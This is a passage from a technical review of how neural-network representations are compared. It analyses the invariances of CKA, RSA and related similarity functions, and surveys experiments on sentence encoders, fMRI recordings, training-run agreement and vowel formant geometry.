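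No function can have a "yes" in every column unless it gives every pair of inputs the same score. Suppose a function were invariant both to shifting all the inputs together and to rescaling each one separately. Let x be one of the vectors and x′ any other point. Subtracting 2x − x′ from every vector moves x to x′ − x. Doubling that vector alone and then undoing the shift puts it at x′ and returns every other vector to where it started. None of these steps changes the score, so it can't depend on where x is.

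A similar argument rules out combining invariance to orthogonal transformations with invariance to a constant added to one vector. We can rotate the space until the direction from x to x′ is the all-ones direction, add the constant that moves x to x′, and rotate back. So a score that is unaffected by the length of each vector must depend on the origin.

### What CKA adds

With the linear kernel, CKA's centring adds invariance to shifts, because centring the kernel matrix is equivalent to centring the activations over inputs. CKA's normalisation adds invariance to overall scale. Multiplying all the activations by α multiplies the kernel matrix by α², and this factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

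Centring a cosine matrix doesn't make CKA invariant to shifts, because the cosines are computed before the centring and depend on the origin. In the running example, CKA between the cosine matrices before and after adding (5, 0, 0) to every vector is 0.68, whereas linear CKA between the same two sets of activations is 1.

Cosine similarity gives shift invariance only if researchers centre the activations over inputs before computing the cosines. The score is then no longer invariant to a separate scale for each input, because doubling one activation vector moves the average, which changes every centred vector.

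With a fixed-bandwidth RBF kernel, CKA changes when all the activations are rescaled. Doubling them raises every RBF score to the fourth power, and CKA's normalisation can only cancel a factor common to all the scores. CKA with an RBF kernel is invariant to overall scale only if the bandwidth grows in proportion to the activations, as it does under the median rule.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, describe a class of measures that centre the similarity matrices and are unaffected by the scale of each matrix. The class includes linear CKA, RBF CKA and distance correlation, which applies the same steps to Euclidean distances. Klabunde and colleagues' table of measures lists distance correlation as sensitive to uniform rescaling, but the formula in their survey makes it invariant. Doubling the activations doubles every distance, and the factor cancels as it does in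 CKA.

### What ranking adds

Spearman RSA and neighbour overlap use only the order of the similarities, which doesn't depend on the RBF kernel's bandwidth σ. They give the same result with the RBF kernel as with Euclidean distance, even if the two networks have different bandwidths, so there is no reason to tune σ or use the RBF kernel for these measures.

Using a separate RBF bandwidth for each input still leaves neighbour overlap unchanged, because each list of neighbours comes from a single row of the matrix. It can change Spearman RSA, which ranks entries from different rows against each other.

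Rounding is the one exception. In 32-bit arithmetic, an RBF score becomes exactly 0 once the distance exceeds about 14σ (about 39σ in 64-bit). With σ at 0.05 times the median distance, at least half of all pairs are 20σ or more apart, so their 32-bit scores all tie at 0. Very large bandwidths cause ties near 1. With σ at 1,000 times the median, the 32-bit score of a pair at the median distance is only about eight rounding steps below 1, so many different distances get the same score.

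The standard Spearman correlation favours predictions with tied ranks, according to *Comparing RDMs*, a documentation page for the Python RSA package rsatoolbox. The page recommends using the average Spearman correlation over random ways of breaking the ties, which has a direct formula.

Spearman RSA ranks the dot products, so with the linear kernel it is invariant to overall scale but not to shifts. In the running example, centring the activations over inputs changes the order of the dot products, so Spearman RSA between the raw and centred activations is −0.5, although linear CKA is 1. The next table lists the invariances that each measure adds to those in the first table.

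| Function | Added by CKA | Added by Spearman RSA and neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | shift, one scale for all inputs | one scale for all inputs |
| Cosine similarity | none | none |
| Pearson correlation | none | none |
| RBF kernel, fixed σ | none | one scale for all inputs |
| RBF kernel, median rule | none | none |

Ranking also removes differences that don't come from any simple change to the activations. Shi and colleagues order the measures by how much of the table of distances each one uses. From least to most:

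- Neighbour overlap depends on which k inputs are nearest to each input.
- Spearman RSA depends on the order of all the distances.
- RSA with Pearson correlation as the comparison depends on the distances up to a positive factor and an added constant.
- Linear CKA depends on the squared distances up to a positive factor.

If two representations have a linear CKA of exactly 1, their squared distances are proportional, so each point has the same neighbours in both, and the distances have the same order. The reverse doesn't hold, because CKA can be below 1 even when the distances have the same order. A CKA slightly below 1 doesn't guarantee similar neighbours either, since two layers can have a linear CKA of 0.98 because they share one large component, even though most neighbours differ.

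### When RSA and CKA are the same measure

Williams proves that RSA and CKA coincide under certain conditions, and the result covers more than the linear kernel. Any of the four functions can be turned into a squared distance:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

where K is the similarity matrix. If a researcher centres these distance matrices and compares them by cosine similarity, the result is exactly CKA with the original function.

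A matrix of Pearson correlations has 1s on its diagonal, so D is 2(1 − r), twice the usual correlation distance. RSA that centres the matrices of correlation distances and compares them with cosine similarity therefore equals CKA on matrices of Pearson correlations. It has the invariances of Pearson correlation, so unlike linear CKA, it can change when the activations are rotated. Williams relates the RBF version to topological RSA, which is designed to reduce the differences between large distances.

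Centring affects how low a score can go. Squared distances are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two uncentred distance matrices can't be negative. For three inputs, Williams finds that this score can't fall below 1/3, however different the networks are. With centring, the lowest possible score is 0. Williams leaves open whether researchers should always centre.

An error in measuring one input affects all the distances to that input, so the entries of a distance matrix aren't independent. The rsatoolbox package offers a "whitened" cosine similarity that corrects for this, and its documentation describes the measure as exactly equivalent to linear CKA.

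Three inputs are enough to see how this works. If all the inputs have equal and independent noise, the simplest model gives each squared distance a variance of 4 units and each pair of distances a covariance of 1. Correcting for this covariance replaces the dot product of two lists of distances, r₁ and r₂, with a multiple of

r₁·r₂ − (sum of r₁)(sum of r₂)/6

For the earlier networks with squared distances (1, 1, 4) and (9, 9, 0), the plain dot product is 18, which gives a cosine similarity of 1/3. The corrected value is 18 − 6 × 18/6 = 0, the same as linear CKA.

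The package computes the score through the CKA formula because computing it directly is far slower. For 1,000 inputs, the covariance matrix would be 499,500 by 499,500. The score is equivalent to linear CKA only with squared Euclidean distances and the cosine_cov option. The corr_cov option also subtracts the average distance, which makes it a different measure.

The method used to compare two sets of distances also determines the invariances of the result. The documentation recommends cosine similarity when only the overall scale of the distances is unknown, Pearson correlation when a distance of zero doesn't mean that two inputs are indistinguishable, and rank correlation when the relation between the two sets of distances may not be linear.

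### Which invariances are right?

Klabunde and colleagues say a measure should be invariant to exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent. Deciding which changes qualify is difficult. Raghu and colleagues would include every invertible linear transformation, whereas Kornblith and colleagues would include only orthogonal transformations and overall scaling.

Their theorem about wide layers has a short proof. If n inputs have linearly independent activation vectors, an invertible matrix can turn those vectors into any other linearly independent set of n vectors in the same space. A score that is invariant to invertible matrices must therefore be the same for all such sets, including the same activations with the inputs shuffled.

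The theorem applies only when there are at least as many units as inputs. Text is plentiful, so researchers who study language models can often avoid the problem by using more inputs, though some inflation remains. For unrelated random activations, the average squared canonical correlation is about p/(n − 1), where p is the number of units in the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. With 4,096 units, this average is about 0.5 for 8,193 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000.

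Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the size of a direction in activation space is informative, which is a better objection when inputs are plentiful. Gradient descent tends to learn first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. A score that ignores the size of directions can't distinguish two networks that share only their largest components from two that share only their smallest. In Kornblith and colleagues' plots, the first two components were similar across CIFAR-10 networks with different random starts. But the later work on dominant datapoints found that the first component can differ a good deal between random starts in very wide or deep networks, so the size of a direction is not always a stable property of what a network learns.

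The two positions are hard to combine, because a score invariant to both orthogonal transformations and the rescaling of individual units is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, so the theorem applies to it. This follows because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

For the last layer before a model's output, theory supports Raghu and colleagues. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, consider models that score each possible output by a dot product, as language models do. An existing theorem covers two such models if they have the same number of units in the last layer and their vectors span the whole space. If the two models give identical probabilities for every input, their last-layer activations are the same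 up to an invertible linear transformation, which the theorem does not restrict to rotations.

Trained models rarely have identical outputs, and the result can fail when outputs are only close. Two models' predicted probabilities can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the usual measure of their difference, even when no linear transformation makes the models' representations similar. This can happen because large changes to extremely unlikely outputs barely affect the KL divergence. But if the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, are close, their representations are guaranteed to be similar up to a linear transformation.

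A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits, but only very loosely. If neither model gives any output a probability below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least about 23 million. When Nielsen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one, matching logits preserved the larger model's linear structure much better than minimising KL divergence did.

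### Changes that the rest of the network can cancel

Hidden layers have their own symmetries, which depend on the architecture. In a ReLU layer, a unit's outgoing weights can cancel any positive rescaling of its activations, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes. Yet all four similarity functions can change. If someone doubles unit 2 in the running example, the scores for a and c change as follows:

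| Function | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | 13 | 31 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.929 | 0.949 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.5 | 0.866 |
| RBF kernel (σ² = 14) | 0.931 | 0.836 |

CKA also changes when a single unit is rescaled. If unit 2 is multiplied by 10, linear CKA between the original layer and its rescaled copy is 0.69, although the two networks compute the same function. The effect can be much greater in wide layers. If p units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, scaling up one of them lowers linear CKA with the original layer towards 1/√p, which is 0.016 for 4,096 units.

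Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested standard measures on this kind of rescaling, using the last hidden layer of pretrained image networks. None of the eight measures that returned a value treated the rescaled layer as equivalent to the original. According to Armenta, canonical correlation analysis and a weighted variant, PWCCA, would. This does not contradict the table of invariances by Kornblith and colleagues, which lists PWCCA as sensitive to linear transformations. When one layer is an exact linear transformation of the other, every canonical correlation is 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights.

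Armenta concludes that hidden activations depend on the network's particular weights, not just on the function it computes, and proposes replacing them with a matrix that records how much each part of the input contributes to each output. This matrix doesn't change under rescaling. But ordinary hidden activations were better than the matrix for detecting images altered to fool a network, with five of six detectors and against all 16 attacks.

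*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) builds the ReLU symmetry into CKA, making it invariant to reordering ReLU units and rescaling them separately. Standardising the units is simpler, but it can amplify units that carry only noise. Multiplying each unit's activations by the norm of its outgoing weights avoids that risk, and the product stays the same when the activations grow and the weights shrink by the same factor. Both methods give up invariance to rotation.

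The symmetries of a language model's residual stream depend on its normalization layers. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, explains that the adjacent weights can cancel any orthogonal transformation of the stream in models with RMSNorm, but only those that keep the all-ones direction fixed in models with LayerNorm. In both, multiplying the whole stream by the same positive number doesn't change the model's output, apart from the effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero.

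LayerNorm permits another change. Because it subtracts each vector's mean, adding a constant to all of a vector's entries makes no difference to the output. This gives each architecture its own suitable functions:

| Activations | Changes that other weights can cancel | Functions for which CKA stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer after a ReLU | reordering units, a separate scale for each unit | none of the four |
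| Residual stream with RMSNorm | any orthogonal transformation, one overall scale | linear, cosine, RBF with the median rule |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | orthogonal transformations that keep the all-ones direction, one overall scale, a constant added to one vector | Pearson |
| Last layer in the models of Nielsen and colleagues | any invertible linear transformation | none of the four |

Pearson correlation is therefore the natural choice for LayerNorm models and, in principle, a poor one for RMSNorm models. In practice it usually differs little from cosine similarity, because the entries of residual-stream vectors average close to zero in most of the models Gupta and colleagues measured.

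Rotated models exist in practice. Karasan cites QuaRot and SpinQuant, two compression methods that rotate the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match. Karasan argues that any statistic researchers interpret as a property of a model's function must have the same value for all such versions of the model.

Karasan tested a method for counting the important components in a set of activations, not a similarity measure. The method compares the variance of each component with a reference made by shuffling each unit's activations separately, so it depends on the choice of axes. In one version of the test, transforming the axes changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the variances of the components stayed the same. The count fed into a score used to decide whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and a median of 26% of these decisions changed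 across five models. Rotation-invariant scores stayed the same and separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about as well.

### How much training narrows the choice

That a network could have different activations doesn't mean that training would produce them. Weight decay, for example, picks out one scale for each ReLU unit. If a unit's squared incoming weights add up to A and its squared outgoing weights to B, rescaling the unit by s changes their contribution to the penalty to

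s²A + B/s²

The weight decay penalty is smallest at a single value of the scaling factor s, where a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. Two fully trained networks with weight decay should therefore not differ by an arbitrary rescaling of their units.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the effect of such a penalty in linear networks with two layers of weights. They derived formulas for all the weights that minimise the training error, and found that these weights allow almost any similarity matrix. In a task where the network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, they could choose weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant.

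Among these solutions, the ones with the smallest total squared weights share the same matrix of dot products, so their hidden activations differ only by an orthogonal transformation. That transformation preserves cosines and distances but can change Pearson correlations. This is a good argument for the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues chose, at least in linear networks with weight decay.

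Braun and colleagues also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces a network towards such a solution, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on new data does not. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave the same result. Two networks that generalise equally well can therefore still have very different similarity matrices.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) conclude in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice of comparison measure matters little for sufficiently hard tasks. They prove that if two networks' activations are linearly related in two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of a unit's nonlinearity, that unit must have a direct counterpart in the other network. For example, if a task requires at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of the units must match.

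That conclusion is too strong for these four functions. In ReLU networks, the theorem allows each matched unit to have its own scale, and none of the four is invariant to rescaling units separately. With softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the scales must match too. The theorem is also most informative about networks with few spare units, but researchers often study networks much larger than their task requires.

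### Symmetries of the inputs

Some equivalent representations aren't related by a linear transformation of their activations. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) give an example with four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, and these directions are 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ doesn't change the information in the layer, since a linear readout can recover the encoded direction perfectly for every φ.

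The similarities nevertheless change. For inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees:

| Score | φ = 0°, inputs 90° apart | φ = 0°, opposite inputs | φ = 45°, inputs 90° apart | φ = 45°, opposite inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product and cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

At φ = 0°, each input activates one unit, so all four inputs are equally far apart. At φ = 45°, each input activates two units and shares one of them with each neighbour, so neighbours are closer together than non-neighbours. No rotation of activation space turns one arrangement into the other, and linear CKA between them is 0.82. Ranking the distances before comparing them doesn't remove the difference, because their order has changed too.

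Adding units reduces the problem if each still responds to half the circle. The cosine between two inputs 90 degrees apart varies by 0.5 with four units but by only 0.025 with 16. If the units respond to narrower ranges, the variation can remain large. Training can also restore the variation. In one simulation, 15 units gradually lined up in four directions, which then drifted together, so the similarity matrix kept changing. In another, a penalty on activation silenced all but four units and left φ undetermined.

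Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. They estimated φ for each network and computed CKA from cosine matrices. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their φ grew (correlation −0.91). Reconstruction error was practically uncorrelated with φ (0.03).

The networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all rotations alike. If upright characters matter more than tilted ones, φ can affect performance, and a similarity score should reflect that. Removing the effect of φ requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which is rarely possible with natural images. CKA also varied with image rotation in three standard pretrained vision models. However, these models were trained on photographs that are usually upright, so the variation may reflect a real difference in what they can do.

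## Experiments that vary the similarity function

The formulas show how the four functions can differ, but how much they differ on real data has to be measured. Several studies have done this by applying different functions to the same vectors. Judging which function is better also requires an outside standard, and researchers have used human judgements of sentences, a classifier's mistakes, agreement between training runs and the known acoustics of vowels.

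### Human judgements of sentence pairs

Parupudi compared nineteen similarity functions on nineteen text encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The test used seven datasets of sentence pairs. Three label each pair with a degree of similarity, two with whether the sentences are paraphrases, and two with whether one sentence implies the other. Parupudi scored each function by the Spearman correlation between its outputs and the labels, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the pairs.

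The outcome depended on the share of an encoder's total variance held by its single most variable unit. That share was above 1% in nine encoders and below 1% in ten. No encoder fell between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. The table gives the average change in Spearman correlation when another function replaces cosine similarity:

| Function | Nine encoders with concentrated variance | Ten encoders with spread-out variance |
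|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between the two vectors | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Manhattan distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RBF kernel | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Linear kernel | −0.152 | −0.019 |

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, unit by unit. Canberra distance does the same but first divides each difference by the sum of the two activations' absolute values. Both give less weight to units with very large activations than Euclidean distance does, because Euclidean distance squares the differences. Spearman correlation reduces the influence of these units further by using only the rank of each activation, so a huge activation counts only as the highest rank.

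Parupudi also compared cosine similarity with the best alternative for each combination of encoder and dataset. The best alternative beat cosine similarity by 0.055 on average where variance was concentrated, and by 0.001 where it was spread out. Choosing the best alternatives after seeing the results overstates their advantage, but Spearman correlation alone beat cosine similarity by 0.053, nearly the full 0.055.

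Pearson correlation, the RBF kernel and the linear kernel didn't beat cosine similarity by a useful amount in either group. A researcher who has trouble with cosine similarity on an encoder with concentrated variance will therefore gain little by switching to any of the three.

The linear kernel did much worse because of vector length. In GPT-2, two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996, so the dot product varies little with angle. If both vectors in a pair are 1% longer than usual, their dot product rises by 2%, which outweighs the difference between a cosine of 0.99 and a cosine of 1. Their squared distance also rises by 2%, but angle affects it much more. At equal lengths, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 has 2.5 times the squared distance of a pair with a cosine of 0.996. When Parupudi scaled all vectors to length 1, the linear kernel matched cosine similarity, because the two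 are equal for vectors of length 1. The advantage of the best alternatives stayed the same, so it didn't come from length.

Across all encoders and datasets, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave results that differed by at most 0.0002. As the earlier formula shows, such a match depends on the vectors having means that are close to zero, or at least similar relative to the spread of the entries. Near-zero means are a plausible explanation here, since Gupta and colleagues found them in most of the language models they measured. Parupudi instead attributes the match to unit length, saying that the two functions order pairs identically when all vectors have length 1. Length can't be the reason, because rescaling a vector changes neither function.

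### A number that predicts when cosine similarity fails

The share of variance in the most variable unit also predicted how much the best alternative would gain. Across the nineteen encoders, the rank correlation was 0.86 and the linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, the most extreme case. The share of variance along the first principal component predicted the gain almost as well (0.94).

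The average cosine between random sentences predicted the gain from the alternatives less well, with a linear correlation of 0.69. E5-large has an average cosine of 0.70, but its most variable unit holds only 0.2% of the variance, and the alternatives gained almost nothing. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower average cosine, 0.57, but one unit holds 15% of its variance, and the best alternative gained 0.067.

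Parupudi also tested whether the dominant directions were responsible for the best alternative's advantage by removing the top principal components. Removing one component reduced the advantage on the nine concentrated encoders by 38%, removing five reduced it by 76%, and removing ten reduced it by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced it by only about 10%, so the loss of ten dimensions alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop. The test isn't conclusive, because the removed components may have held other information too.

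Removing the top ten components from the vectors also seems to work better than replacing cosine similarity with another function. On the nine concentrated encoders, switching to the best alternative raises the average correlation with the labels from 0.324 to about 0.379, while removing the components and keeping cosine similarity raises it to 0.417. However, estimating the components requires a sample of other vectors, whereas Spearman correlation requires only the two vectors being compared.

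The study is limited by its short sentences and mostly English encoders. Cosine similarity also tended to do badly in general on encoders with concentrated variance. Controlling for how well cosine similarity did barely changed the link between concentration and gain (0.93), but the effects of concentration and poor cosine performance are hard to separate fully because only one encoder combined well-spread variance with poor cosine results. The implication datasets are also an odd test of similarity, since "a dog is running" implies "an animal is moving" but not the reverse, and all these functions give the same score in both directions. On one of these datasets, cosine similarity had a correlation of just 0.089 with the labels on the concentrated encoders.

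### Confusions between brain patterns

Human ratings may not reflect how a brain region or a network uses its activations. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore looked for a standard within the brain recordings. They reasoned that two brain states are similar if a classifier tends to confuse them. Using functional MRI data, they trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of pictures and recorded its accuracy. They ranked all the pairs with each of 17 similarity functions and again used Spearman correlation to measure how well each ranking matched the classifier's confusions.

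The data came from two earlier experiments. In one, 20 people sorted 16 geometric shapes into categories. In the other, 14 people judged the sizes of objects in 54 natural images. The table compares some of the functions with Pearson correlation. The numbers are z statistics, which measure how clearly two functions differ, not how large the difference is. A positive value means the function did better than Pearson correlation.

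| Function | Geometric shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | +12.1 | −5.2 |
| Cosine similarity | +4.5 | −22.8 |
| Dot product | +4.1 | −29.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −3.2 | +10.3 |

Pearson correlation did worse than Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the dot product on the shapes, but better than all three on the natural images. The RBF kernel wasn't tested, but it would have ranked the pairs exactly as Euclidean distance did. The best function overall for the shapes was closely related to Euclidean distance, and the best for the natural images was a version of Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for voxels that vary together.

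The similarity function that best matched the classifier depended much more on the experiment than on the brain region. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how well each function matched the classifier in each of 12 regions, then correlated these results between regions. The average correlation was 0.95 within the shapes experiment and 0.96 within the images experiment, but −0.27 between the two experiments. However, all 12 regions are in the visual part of the brain, because the researchers chose the regions where classifiers worked best. A finer map of the shapes data also showed some areas where Euclidean distance did best and others where Mahalanobis distance did.

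The two experiments used different pictures, tasks and participants, so it isn't clear why their results differed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance suits the shapes because these varied in four separate features (colour, shape, size and position), whereas the features of natural images vary together. Testing this would require showing both sets of pictures to the same people with the same task.

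A second test used 8,640 sets of three images to check the natural-image result. It measured how often each function rated the first image as more similar to one of the same shape than to one of a different shape. The functions that matched the classifier best also tended to do best here (r = 0.63 across 14 functions). The correlation with the results from the geometric shapes was −0.81. Because the test reuses the natural-image recordings, it supports the method but doesn't show that the best function would also perform best on new data.

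The researchers also chose the number of voxels separately for each function, using the number that gave the best match to the classifier on a separate part of the data. This is fair to functions that work best with fewer voxels, but it means the functions weren't always compared on the same vectors.

The choice of function can also affect which artificial network seems more like the brain. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* uses RSA to compare functional MRI responses with two image networks, the older AlexNet and the image half of CLIP. CLIP generally matched the brain less well than AlexNet did when measured with correlation distance, but slightly better with Euclidean distance.

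### Agreement between training runs

A third standard comes from training the same network several times with different random starting weights. The copies perform about equally well, so it seems reasonable to prefer a function that gives them high similarity. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. For every layer of every copy, they computed the distances between the activation vectors of 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. They defined the consistency of two copies as the squared Pearson correlation between their two sets of distances, and averaged it over all 45 pairs.

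In the last layer, consistency depended strongly on the distance function:

| Vectors compared | Correlation distance (1 − r) | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual images | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Averages of the ten categories | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Two copies shared less than half of the variance in their distances under correlation distance, and about three quarters under Euclidean distance. The arrangement of categories was mostly the same across copies, while the positions of individual images within a category differed more. Consistency between copies fell with depth under every function that Mehrer and colleagues tried, including cosine distance and the difference between the vectors' norms.

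The choice of function affected the last layer's consistency more than training with dropout did. Under correlation distance, dropout raised consistency from 0.44 to at most 0.65. Switching to Euclidean distance raised it to 0.74 without any change to the networks.

The high consistency of Euclidean distance doesn't make it the better function. Mehrer and colleagues attribute this consistency partly to differences in overall activation strength, which can hide finer differences in the pattern. If an image produces an unusually strong response in every copy, it is far from most other images in every copy, and these large distances make the matrices correlate. Scaling the vectors to length 1 before computing Euclidean distance lowered the consistency.

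Another possible explanation for the low consistency was the sensitivity of correlation and cosine distance to rotations and to the choice of origin. Centring over inputs raised consistency for both functions, but the effect was fairly small, so the position of the origin probably explains little of the disagreement.

A more serious problem is that consistency doesn't measure how much a network has learned. It was high after the first pass through the training images and fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.91 with test accuracy. Selecting networks only for high consistency would therefore favor those that had barely begun to learn.

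A similarity function can also make all training runs look alike if it gives almost the same set of scores for any network, as the RBF kernel does in CKA when the bandwidth is tiny. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) therefore uses the difference between training runs as a baseline for judging other changes. In its tests on the language model BERT, almost all of a layer's principal components had to be removed before the layer's CKA distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two training runs. CKA is consistent between runs partly because it responds so little to the loss of small components.

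Later studies have applied the consistency test to other networks, but they don't settle how much the distance function matters. *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings* (2023) reports a test on networks that turn spoken words into vectors, using linear CKA instead of correlations between distances. Average scores were above 0.87 for every decoding-based training objective, but they can't be compared with the 0.44 or the 0.74 because they come from a different formula. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) describes a design much like Mehrer and colleagues' for language models, with ten training runs for each of three objectives and comparisons of all 45 pairs of runs within each objective.

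In *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations*, Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026) used a different baseline, measuring how much a network's distances between images changed when they altered the images in ways that left its classification performance above 95%. For most pairs among 19 models, the difference between the models was larger than this baseline. A similar test could compare similarity functions. The better function would show small differences for harmless changes and large differences for important ones.

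### Vowels with a known geometry

None of these standards gives the correct distances between inputs. For vowels, phonetics supplies a good approximation. A vowel's sound depends largely on its first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which researchers can measure from a recording. Each vowel category therefore has a position in a plane with the two formants as axes, and the distances in that plane don't depend on any of the networks under study.

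Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested how much a comparison of speech models depends on the researcher's choices. They compared 27 representations on recordings in fifteen languages, including pretrained speech models, standard sound features that involve no learning, and untrained networks. For each representation, they averaged the activation vectors for each vowel category, computed the cosine distances between categories, and measured the rank correlation between these distances and the Euclidean distances in the formant plane.

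The median score was 0.900 for the pretrained models and 0.854 for the standard features, a gap of 0.047. Untrained networks scored 0.502, and a perfect match would score 1. Khaous and Wisniewski express the effect of every choice as a percentage of the range from 0.502 to 1, so the 0.047 gap is 9.4%.

Their most striking result is how much the gap between one pretrained model and one set of standard features depended on which vowels they included. English has 28 vowel categories in their data. With five categories chosen at random, the gap averaged 0.0545, but two such sets gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times as much. The standard deviation of the gap across random sets fell from 0.144 with five categories to 0.023 with twenty.

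The figure of 0.146 can't be compared directly with the effect of changing the distance function, because it comes from two representations in one language and from very small sets. Khaous and Wisniewski also put the effects of the main choices on a common scale, using the gap between the pretrained models and the standard features. For the choice of vowels, they took the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles across random draws of 14 categories.

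| Choice changed | Shift in the gap, % of the interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowel categories to include | 10.7 | 9.5 to 12.1 |
| Minimum vowel duration, 0 or 100 ms | 8.6 | −4.1 to 21.1 |
| English vowels in 28 or 12 categories | 8.3 | −7.9 to 16.6 |
| Euclidean or cosine distance in the formant plane | 7.2 | −5.4 to 16.5 |
| Best layer, or the same relative depth for every model | −4.9 | −12.0 to −0.8 |
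| Mean or median of each category's vectors | 0.8 | −2.5 to 4.0 |

Changing the distance function moved the gap by 0.036, while changing the vowels moved it by 0.053, about one and a half times as much. That is a much smaller difference than the 0.146 suggests. Changing the function also made the gap 1.77 times as large, so its effect is not negligible. The effect is uncertain, however, because it varied between languages, and its 95% interval includes zero. The interval for the choice of vowels is narrow largely because it reflects repeated draws from English alone, and Khaous and Wisniewski warn against comparing the two intervals.

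In the table, the similarity function changes only for the formant plane, not for the models' activations. The change is drastic because the formant measurements are standardised, which puts the origin near the average vowel, and cosine distance compares only the vowels' directions from that point. A vowel near the centre of the plane, such as the first sound in "about", has no stable direction, and two vowels in the same direction from the centre count as identical even if one is much farther out. Phoneticians normally use Euclidean distance to compare vowels in this plane, so the table may overstate the effect of choosing between two reasonable functions.

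The rankings were more stable than the gap. The order of the 27 representations was much the same with either distance (rank correlation 0.93), but the order of the fifteen languages changed a good deal (0.43). Comparisons of how well different models capture vowel geometry are therefore safer than comparisons between languages, such as a claim that models capture it better in French than in Thai.

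The choice of similarity function can also change the conclusion about another method. Khaous and Wisniewski ran five versions of an analysis testing whether RSA and CKA respond differently to the number of vowel categories. In four of them, switching between Euclidean and cosine distance changed the answer.

They also found a rounding problem in cosine distance. If two vectors are nearly parallel, their cosine is almost 1, and subtracting it from 1 in 32-bit arithmetic loses most of the significant digits. This scrambled the order of the smallest distances in untrained networks, the image model they used as a control, and the last layers of some trained models. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic moved one score from 0.794 to 0.891, almost a fifth of the whole interval. At the layers used for the main results, the switch changed no score by more than 0.0066.

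### Why the standards can favour different functions

The four standards reward different properties, so a function can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a system responds to cats and dogs in directions at right angles to each other, and responds ten times as strongly to bright pictures as to dim ones. Give the dim pictures a norm of 1 and the bright ones a norm of 10:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
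|---|---|---|
| Dim cat and bright cat | 1 | 9 |
| Dim cat and dim dog | 0 | 1.41 |

People who rate the pictures by animal will put the two cats together, which favours cosine similarity. The errors of a classifier working from noisy recordings will favour Euclidean distance. If the noise in each unit has a standard deviation of 1, even the best possible classifier correctly tells the dim cat from the dim dog only about 76% of the time, but it almost never confuses the dim cat with the bright cat.

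Agreement between training runs could favour either Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance will show more agreement if every run responds more strongly to bright pictures but arranges the animals differently. Cosine similarity will show more if the runs arrange the animals in the same way but differ in how strongly they respond to each picture. Comparison with a known geometry favours whichever function reflects the property that the geometry describes. If that property is brightness, cosine similarity discards the relevant information by ignoring vector length, but if it is the kind of animal, differences in length obscure the comparison.

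When the data are noisy, the classifier standard is also biased toward Mahalanobis distance, because it measures how far apart two patterns are relative to the noise, which is roughly what Mahalanobis distance measures. This may partly explain why Mahalanobis distance performed best on the natural images. Artificial networks usually have no noise of this kind, so a result from functional MRI may not apply to them.

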